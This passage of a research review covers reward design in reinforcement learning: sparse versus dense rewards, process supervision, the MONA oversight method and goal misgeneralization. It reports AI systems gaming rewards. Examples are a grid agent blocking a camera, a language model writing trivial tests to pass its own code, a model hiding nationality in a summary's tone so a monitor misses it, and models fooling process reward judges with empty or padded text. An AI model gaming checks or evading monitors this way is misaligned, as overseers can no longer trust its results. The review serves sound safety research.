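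The main counterargument to Yue and colleagues comes from longer training. The model in *Scaling Up RL* improved by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. But these gains are in single-attempt accuracy, so they could come from greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already makes it almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries and so make it stop solving other problems. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through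 the data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although the model stopped solving a larger number of others. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. They got stronger evidence by updating the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

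A model can learn from a problem even when all its attempts fail. GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt in a group gets the same score, but Chen and colleagues describe a reward of −1 for a wrong answer. Training directly on that score makes the failed attempts less probable and leaves more probability for approaches the model hasn't tried.

The broadest recent comparison points back towards reliability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Yang divides each gain in accuracy into three parts:

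- **Finishing** is giving an answer before the token limit.
- **Reliability** is being right more often once finished.
- **Reach** is solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

Suppose a model finishes half its attempts and gets 80% of those right, so its accuracy is 40%. If training teaches it to finish 70% of its attempts, its accuracy rises to 56%, even though its finished answers are still right 80% of the time.

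On physics problems, the four models whose starting models often ran out of tokens at the training limit gained an average of 7.8 percentage points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. The other sixteen gained 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

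ProRL v2, which had prolonged training, was one of the models that gained only by finishing. Most of the models had trained mainly on mathematics, which makes physics a hard test for them, but the reach results for mathematics were also small. The study's main limitation is that all 20 models started from ones that already reasoned at length, usually after learning from a stronger model, so they may have had less left to discover. None had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

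Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying the physical setup of each problem. None clearly improved on plain outcome training on new problems. The model's success rate on a problem rose only after it had solved that problem once.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a million to one in two, the model can do something it could not do in practice before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would solve any problem given enough attempts. Outcome training rarely makes such a jump directly, but it can get there through easier problems, as it did in the star-graph experiment described earlier. The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary outcome training of open models has mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but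 that the reward itself doesn't prevent a model from learning new ones.

### How to spend a larger budget

A designer with more compute can keep the sparse reward and buy more attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues, in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide them. The total number of attempts is

C = B × n × M,

where B is the number of problems in each update, n the number of attempts per problem and M the number of updates. With B = 32, a budget of a million attempts allows about 3,900 updates if n = 8, but only 61 if n = 512.

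The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an easy set of problems, which it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts. On both sets, the best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off. On the easy set it stopped growing at about 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better.

The best n levelled off earlier on the hard set. Many of the extra attempts in larger groups went to problems that the model never solved, while smaller groups allowed more updates on the problems where it had begun to succeed. This agrees with the key-and-chest experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, in which small groups made better use of the same number of attempts.

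On easy problems, a large n mainly increased the share that the model got right four times out of four, while on hard problems it mainly increased the share that the model solved at least once in four attempts. More compute can therefore help a model find rare successes without a denser reward, but for a given model and set of problems, it eventually stops helping. After that, a designer needs different problems, a better base model or more informative feedback.

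### Partial credit in long agent tasks

When a model acts as an agent, for example to fix a bug in a large program, each attempt takes longer and succeeds less often. Guo and colleagues write that slow evaluation kept them from using much reinforcement learning on software engineering, and that R1 improved little on such tasks as a result.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix about 280 real bugs by typing commands into an isolated computer. The first run failed. The model earned a reward only if the project's tests passed, and within about 30 steps its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens.

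Over five more runs, Verma stabilized the training and added partial credit for signs of progress, such as running commands and changing the code. The last run stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model didn't get better at fixing bugs. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, the average reward fell from about 0.196 to 0.181, and the highest rewards still came from the same bugs.

According to Verma, partial credit preserved the training signal because attempts in a group no longer all scored zero. But it rewarded the model for activity instead of for fixing bugs. Scoring the fraction of tests passed, as *Scaling Up RL* did, would have been closer to the goal, but 95% of attempts passed no tests, so that score would also have been zero most of the time. The small number of bugs and the model's limited ability probably also contributed to the failure, and the runs don't show how much each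 cause mattered.

Verma's search agent gamed a reward made up of several components, so Verma made the reward depend on a correct answer. This stops an agent from earning bonuses for useless activity. But an agent that never answers correctly gets no bonuses, so the change can't help it reach a first success.

For the coding model, Verma recommends on-policy distillation, which gives feedback on every token. The model makes its own attempt, and at each point a stronger teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The model can learn from failed attempts, but the teacher has to be able to do the task. Running the teacher takes compute, and Verma's plan gives it four of the eight GPUs.

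Verma had not shown that this method works for the coding model. A trial on primary-school mathematics confirmed that the software worked, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. There is reason for caution, because step values estimated with stronger models didn't help in the earlier study of a model with zero reward. In distillation, however, the teacher supplies the probabilities of better tokens instead of a score for the tokens the model chose.

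For tasks such as writing a report, no program can check the result. A designer can have another model comment on the work or grade it against a rubric (a list of criteria). A rubric can make a reward finer without making it a process reward, because the grader can apply every criterion to the finished report. Written comments can carry more information than a score, but training needs a way to turn them into an update. Both methods depend on a model's judgement, and Guo and colleagues warn that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. They limited reinforcement learning on such tasks to a few hundred steps.

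These projects don't show a clear trend towards sparser or denser rewards as compute budgets grow. DeepSeek had a very large budget and dropped process rewards, partly to save compute. NVIDIA's researchers used partial credit even though their model was already competent. Du and colleagues used a curriculum for their agents in 2026 and kept the reward sparse. How much extra work the feedback takes and how closely it tracks the goal seem to matter at least as much as the size of the budget. For example, a designer who runs tests anyway can use the results to give partial credit with very little extra work.

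In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that expensive compute should lead to richer tasks and more informative rewards. They predicted in August 2025 that within about a year, an attempt at a typical task would take 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $7.50. With 64 attempts per task and five uses of each task, compute would cost $2,400 per task. A laboratory that spent only $100 creating such a task would waste much of that compute on a weak training signal, so they expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars per task.

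Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it would profit if laboratories followed this advice. The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. It takes its 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1's training, but Guo and colleagues report 16, and using that number would lower the total to $600. The $15 is the price customers paid to use a model, and a laboratory may pay much less to run it.

The main argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. If compute and well-made tasks are complements, a larger compute budget makes it worth spending more on informative rewards. This is the opposite of what we would expect if designers used dense rewards only to make up for a lack of compute. But a carefully built task can still give just one pass-or-fail reward at the end, so spending more on each task may not make the rewards within an attempt denser.

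## Whether rewarding steps constrains behaviour

Rewarding steps to save compute also changes which strategies earn reward in training. The second claim is that this makes the system safer by leaving it less freedom in how it reaches a result.

### The argument for safety

Suppose a company trains an assistant on how satisfied its users say they are after a month. The assistant can raise that score by being useful, but also by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case like this. If users instead rate each action as it happens, and training uses only that rating, the assistant gets no extra reward for steering that raises satisfaction weeks later. It might still influence users' preferences, but training would not reinforce this.

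The second part of the argument is that people can only approve a step reliably if they understand it, so step rewards favour methods that people can follow. An outcome reward favours any method that gets the result, including ones nobody foresaw. A designer can penalise bad strategies, but only after somebody notices them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed outcome-based objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

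In their model, an outcome can be a whole history of observations, so a reward for what the agent has brought about so far is still outcome-based, even if it arrives at every step. The safety argument therefore needs more than dense rewards. It also matters whether a program, a person or a trained model judges each step, and whether an action is judged on how sensible it looks in advance or on what it leads to. It matters, too, whether training credits later rewards to earlier actions, as most reinforcement learning does.

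### Early comparisons on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on primary-school word problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong, and how often human raters found a wrong step in solutions that reached the right answer. In one such solution, the model correctly calculated that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in one step that "there are 2 days in a day".

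The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Either a majority vote or a reward model (a second model trained to judge solutions) then selected one.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
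| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the judge's scores | Outcome-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the judge's scores | Step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training the model to imitate human worked solutions barely changed the share of wrong answers, but it greatly reduced the share of right answers with wrong reasoning. This comparison changed several things at once, since the solutions also taught the model how to solve the problems.

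The last two rows, a closer comparison, show no clear difference between a judge trained on step labels and one trained on final answers. The outcome-trained judge had apparently learned to check reasoning too. Its scores agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the judge than working out the answer. The reasoning-error rates are noisy, however. The 3.4% would be 0% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 6.8% if one was enough.

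They also warn that process and outcome probably agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. In mathematics, a wrong step rarely helps a model reach the right answer, but a model that manipulates users can raise their reported satisfaction.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and far more data. They trained a judge based on GPT-4 on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When this judge picked the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choices were correct 78.2% of the time. It clearly beat a judge trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent science and mathematics exams, the judge trained on steps scored 72.9% and the judge trained on final answers scored 63.8%.

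These two judges had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled comparison. They used their large step-trained judge to label one set of solutions in two ways, step by step and as a whole, then trained small judges on each set of labels. The step labels worked better at every amount of data, which is evidence that density helps even when the labels come from the same source. Whole-solution labels from the large judge also worked better than labels based only on the final answer, because the large judge could reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

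Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" and say that it has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their results show that a reward model trained on step labels evaluates existing solutions better than one trained on final answers. But they did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the results provide little evidence about what a model would do if it were trained to get high scores from the step-level reward model.

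### Stopping later rewards from reaching earlier actions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the part of the safety argument that concerns planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method from Google DeepMind that works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing tests for a program.
2. An overseer scores how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
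3. Training makes the action more or less likely based on this score and any immediate reward.
4. If later actions earn rewards, training does not credit them to the earlier action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the other terms are later rewards and γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces all the later terms with the overseer's approval, A, and favours actions with a high r₀ + A. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

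One of the three experiments used a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. If the intended route took 10 steps and this trick took 30, the intended route would earn 0.90 and the trick 1.70. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the trick because it credits the second box to the earlier move that blocked the camera. MONA rewards blocking the camera only if the overseer approves of it.

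The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In the first of these, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

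In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

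Models penalized for visible bad reasoning have sometimes hidden their misconduct without stopping it. But the penalty does not seem to be the cause here, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In all three experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same step rewards and differed only in how far back training credited later rewards. Ordinary training produced gaming every time. Step rewards alone did not shorten the agent's planning, because training still credited early actions for the later rewards they made possible. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the second claim, though it comes from environments the researchers designed to make multi-step gaming possible.

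MONA's protection also depends on how approval is decided. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected decisions again. The process rewards described earlier, which are estimated from repeated continuations, similarly depend on real outcomes, so they lack MONA's protection even though they are dense.

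### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where designers can still usually detect and correct reward gaming. They present it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

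MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent could also mislead the overseer about a single action. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate reliably, and for a highly capable system those steps could be very small.

The overseer's foresight does not have to be perfect. In the grid world, the researchers added noise to the approval scores. The agent then needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera, so noisier approval narrowed the range of horizons that worked. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent succeeded without blocking the camera.

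*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version of the grid world. Ordinary training led to gaming in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to gaming in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast, but Heath did not repeat the full training, so it is not an independent replication.

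Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to gaming. The best run showed no gaming, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to game it, so this result is weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

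### Bonuses that are worth more than the goal

Dense rewards can also create ways of gaming that a sparse reward would not. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) recount in *ELLA* that the agent learned to ride in circles and collect the shaping reward repeatedly. This can happen whenever a reward for moving closer to the goal has no matching penalty for moving away, because the agent then earns reward on part of every lap.

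Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a similar case in 2016. They had trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it circled, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

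Adding a reward for finishing may not fix such a problem. Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and a boat that circles hits a target every 10 steps, for 1 point each, earning 100 points in total. Finishing the race takes 400 steps, earns 20 points from targets along the way and ends the episode. The boat then scores more by finishing than by circling only if the reward for finishing is more than 80 points.

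Discounting makes the gap larger, because the reward for finishing arrives late. With γ = 0.99, a reward 400 steps away counts for 1.8% of its full value. At the start, circling is then worth about 9.5 points and the targets along the course about 4.4, so the reward for finishing has to be more than about 281 points for finishing to be worth more than circling. A designer who sets it at 100 would get a boat that circles, even though 100 looks large next to a bonus of 1.

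Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because the agent loses any reward it gained by moving closer when it moves away. Mirchandani and colleagues use a different method in a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box". They give a bonus for each relevant subtask, such as going to the ball, at most once per episode. If the agent completes the whole instruction, they subtract all the bonuses from its final reward, adjusted for discounting, so a successful episode earns the same total reward as it would without bonuses. A failed episode keeps its bonuses, so they must be small enough that it never earns more than a successful one.

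### Stronger agents find more flaws

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examines how gaming changes as agents become more capable. It tests nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal in the wrong way, and some covered only part of what mattered. The researchers trained agents on each flawed reward, varying factors such as network size and training time, then scored them by the true reward.

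More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain capability level. In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, but agents with larger networks kept it on the ramp indefinitely. This raised the average speed because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway.

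The study varied the agent's capability and the content of the reward, not its density, but the results are still relevant to designers who use dense rewards because their compute budget is small. Such a reward may look safe only because the agent hasn't trained long enough to find its flaws. If the designer later gets more compute and keeps the same reward, the agent could start gaming it.

### Gaming a judge of reasoning

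Rewards for reasoning steps usually come from a trained model, called a process reward model, because no simple program can check whether a step in an argument is sound. DeepSeek gave up process rewards partly because language models can game these reward models. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens. They tried two process reward models, each time using only its scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME.

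With the first judge, Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. The rest remained after rewording, but it did not make the answers much more accurate.

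The second judge, Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, and a solution's score is the score of its worst step. The model soon got a perfect score by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes but doesn't solve the problem.

These runs show that a dense reward can rise almost to its maximum without any progress on the task. The model was small, the problems were very hard, and nothing in the reward depended on the final answer. Accuracy was near zero from the start, so the runs are not evidence that process rewards ruin a competent model.

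The effect of rewarding steps also depends on how the designer combines the scores. If a model earns the sum of its scores, ten steps at 0.9 each earn 9 points and three such steps earn 2.7, so the model can gain by adding unnecessary steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research that identified summing as a main cause of this kind of gaming and substantially reduced it by using the lowest future score instead. Taking the lowest score removes the reward for padding but, as the Qwen result shows, it can favour a model that avoids saying anything it might get wrong.

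A similar problem appeared in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), in which researchers trained a model to judge answers and explain its judgements. The model received a process reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critique many times, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward, for reaching the right judgement, fell. The researchers then had the program that compared critiques check for repetition first. An earlier version rewarded the model for how many of the human critiques it matched, which led it to write too many critiques.

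Models also game a learned judge when its scores are spread over a longer conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations. In both cases, performance on a separate evaluation first improved and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. Some of the tricks were also the same, such as asking several questions at once. A model can do this in a single reply, so shortening the planning horizon, as MONA does, would not remove the trick.

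None of these experiments changed only the density of the reward. The coding experiment described at the start came closest, and in it partial credit barely changed the amount of cheating.

### Tying step rewards to results

Some designers reward steps only when the result is also right. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that learns to judge long answers and can use tools to look up evidence. It earns a reward for using tools only if its final judgement is correct. The model searched too much without that condition, and too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgement. Like Verma's condition for a search agent, this one gives no help to a model that never succeeds.

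*ProCredit* (2026) removes the learned judge. It takes the program that checks whether an agent has completed a task and runs it on intermediate states during training. The agent gets credit when an action makes more of the checks pass. Fluent but empty text earns nothing, because the checks test the state of the environment.

This protection differs from MONA's and is hard to combine with it, because *ProCredit* rewards actions for what they achieve, while MONA requires that approval not depend on an action's results. If an agent could interfere with the checks, as the grid-world agent did with the camera, rewarding each newly passed check would encourage it to do so.

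## Tests of which goal was learned

Even a reward that nobody can game does not determine which goal a system learns. In training, the agent in the seven-position corridor always had the key by the time it needed one, so it earned a perfect score while ignoring whether it held the key.

If two policies take the same actions in every training situation, any reward function gives both the same score, whether the reward arrives once at the end or at every step. A designer can tell the policies apart only in a situation where they act differently.

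Reward density could still affect which of the two policies training produces, since the reward influences what an agent learns first. Researchers have to test this by moving trained agents into changed environments.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The best known uses the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles well, so it had kept its abilities.

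This reward was correct and about as sparse as a reward can be. Goal misgeneralization therefore doesn't require shaping.

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. When they did this in 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin and carried on to the end much less often, and they did so even less often at higher percentages. The reward function stayed the same throughout.

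The researchers also examined the agent's two learned parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In 950 game images, the critic's estimates were high near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The critic seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

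The critic turns a sparse reward into an estimate of future reward at every step, and training uses that estimate to judge actions. So a designer who keeps the reward sparse to avoid proxies can still end up training on a dense proxy that the critic has learned.

In a maze game, an agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped more as the region grew, but the agent relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the training goal was a yellow line, and nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases).

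The keys experiment is the most relevant to reward density. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, which earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

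The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys partly because collecting them is less sparse than opening chests. They expect learned proxies in general to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they are either simpler or denser. If so, training on a sparse reward pushes the agent towards a denser substitute that the designer didn't choose. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since keys differ from chests in other ways too.

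An agent that fails may have learned a wrong goal or merely broken down. To distinguish the two in a small grid world, the researchers calculated for each path the probability that the agent was heading for some square rather than following a rule with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the games the researchers judged by behaviour.

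### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure with frequent rewards. In their grid world, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shielded agent destroys the next monster that hits it. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then switch to apples.

One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even when this meant getting fewer apples. Its training experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since it had eaten apples and had never earned anything for a shield, but preferring shields had worked well enough during training.

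Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Episodes of both lengths worked better than 25-step ones because they included periods without monsters. Running more 25-step episodes would mostly have repeated the same situations, so the improvement is stronger evidence that varied training helps than that a larger budget does.

Another of their experiments does involve the amount of training. An agent earned a reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose to a peak, and then it cut down every tree in most copies of its environment. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing. Stopping training at the peak would have left an agent that had excellent scores but was about to destroy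 its own source of reward. More training corrected the problem here, but only because the trees could grow back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

Frequent feedback can also fail even when the agent can see it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world, and learned to do this by following an expert bot. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could observe both. When the expert was replaced with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following the bot despite repeated penalties.

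### Average reward and worst-case regret

If only revealing situations can separate two goals, training has to include enough of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how common they have to be under two training objectives. Here, a level is revealing if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose a substantial amount of the true reward.

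Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over the training levels, and in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels are revealing, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. The first theorem states that if

α ≤ ε,

then at least one policy that training would accept pursues the proxy perfectly, and does badly wherever revealing levels are common.

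For example, suppose a mouse must find cheese that is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point of reward on the remaining level, so its average reward is at most 0.001 below the best. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it can end with this mouse. The theorem shows only that such a mouse is possible. Whether training produces it depends on the network and the algorithm.

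The alternative objective uses regret, which is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the return this policy gets. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and training minimizes regret on those. The corner-seeking mouse's success on the 999 easy levels no longer masks its failure, because the adversary picks the one level with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret may be close to 1. A perfect policy has no regret on any level, so the second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return after any change in how often each level appears.

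The theorem requires the adversary to choose levels by regret, not simply by low reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that picked the levels where the mouse earned least. Walls made the cheese unreachable in about 80% of the levels it collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels, and the mice learned almost nothing. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because no mouse could do better on an impossible level, so the regret there is zero.

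They tested ordinary training in three grid worlds, with revealing levels making up anything from none of the training levels to all of them.

| Task | Proxy | Share of revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

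In CoinRun, 2% was enough to help a great deal, so there is no general threshold. Part of the variation comes from how easily the network can detect the proxy. In the dish task, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once, to make a clear case of misgeneralization more likely. When they encoded each position once and kept the reward the same, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few revealing levels.

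The regret-based methods collect levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One of them also edits these levels to make similar ones. In most cases they needed far fewer revealing levels. The best version, which could calculate the highest possible return exactly, worked at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When no training level was revealing, the method that edits levels could still succeed if its edits could create revealing ones.

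A more realistic version estimates the highest possible return from the best attempt so far. On the keys task, this estimate was too low in the revealing levels, where chests are rare and the mouse was unlikely to open many by chance. Levels with a lot of room for improvement therefore looked as if they had little. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. Rare success makes sparse rewards hard to learn from, and it also makes it harder to find the situations that would correct a wrong goal.

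Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the training budget, so their paper gives the most direct evidence on whether more training corrects a wrong goal. On the dish task, they extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When one level in 1,000 was revealing, the mouse gradually stopped going for the dish. As revealing levels became rarer than that, the extra training helped less, and the mouse still did worse than mice trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps. The theorem predicts some benefit from more training, because it makes ε smaller.

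Choosing levels by regret also takes compute. A standard run on this task took about 40 minutes with ordinary training and about 80 minutes with a regret-based method. But 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training would take about five hours at the same speed, so choosing the levels was the better use of the extra compute.

This approach doesn't require the designer to know in advance which proxy the system might learn, but the designer must be able to train the system in the revealing situations with a correct reward. Both theorems hold for sparse and dense rewards. The earlier curricula saved compute by selecting tasks that the learner could sometimes solve, but such a task can still reveal nothing about the learner's goal.

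### Does shaping hide a wrong goal?

The argument against shaping is that a policy can learn to pursue the bonus instead of the task. For example, a designer might add a bonus for picking up keys. In training, every key helps to open something, so the bonus and the task reward rise together. The policy learns to fetch keys wherever it sees them, which looks like good progress. It then keeps fetching them in a building where extra keys are useless.

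An example with invented numbers shows how the score could conceal this in the keys task. Suppose a chest is worth 1 and the designer adds 0.2 for each key. On a training level with three keys and ten chests, an agent that takes only the keys it needs and an agent that takes every key both collect three keys and open three chests, for a total of 3.6. On a new level with ten keys and three chests, the first agent again earns 3.6, but the second takes all ten keys, opens the three chests and earns 5. A designer monitoring the shaped total would see the score rise because the agent took keys it didn't need. The number of chests opened per step would reveal the problem, because the second agent wastes steps collecting the extra keys.

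If an agent collects extra keys while the bonus is still in place, the cause is a flawed reward, not goal misgeneralization. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to collect extra keys, but it wouldn't help distinguish the two agents in training, where they behave identically.

The charge is therefore a sound warning about evaluation. A designer who trains on a shaped reward should test the system on the plain task reward, in situations where the subgoal no longer helps. The charge is weaker as a claim about causes, because the agent in the original keys experiment learned to hoard keys even though it was rewarded only for opening chests.

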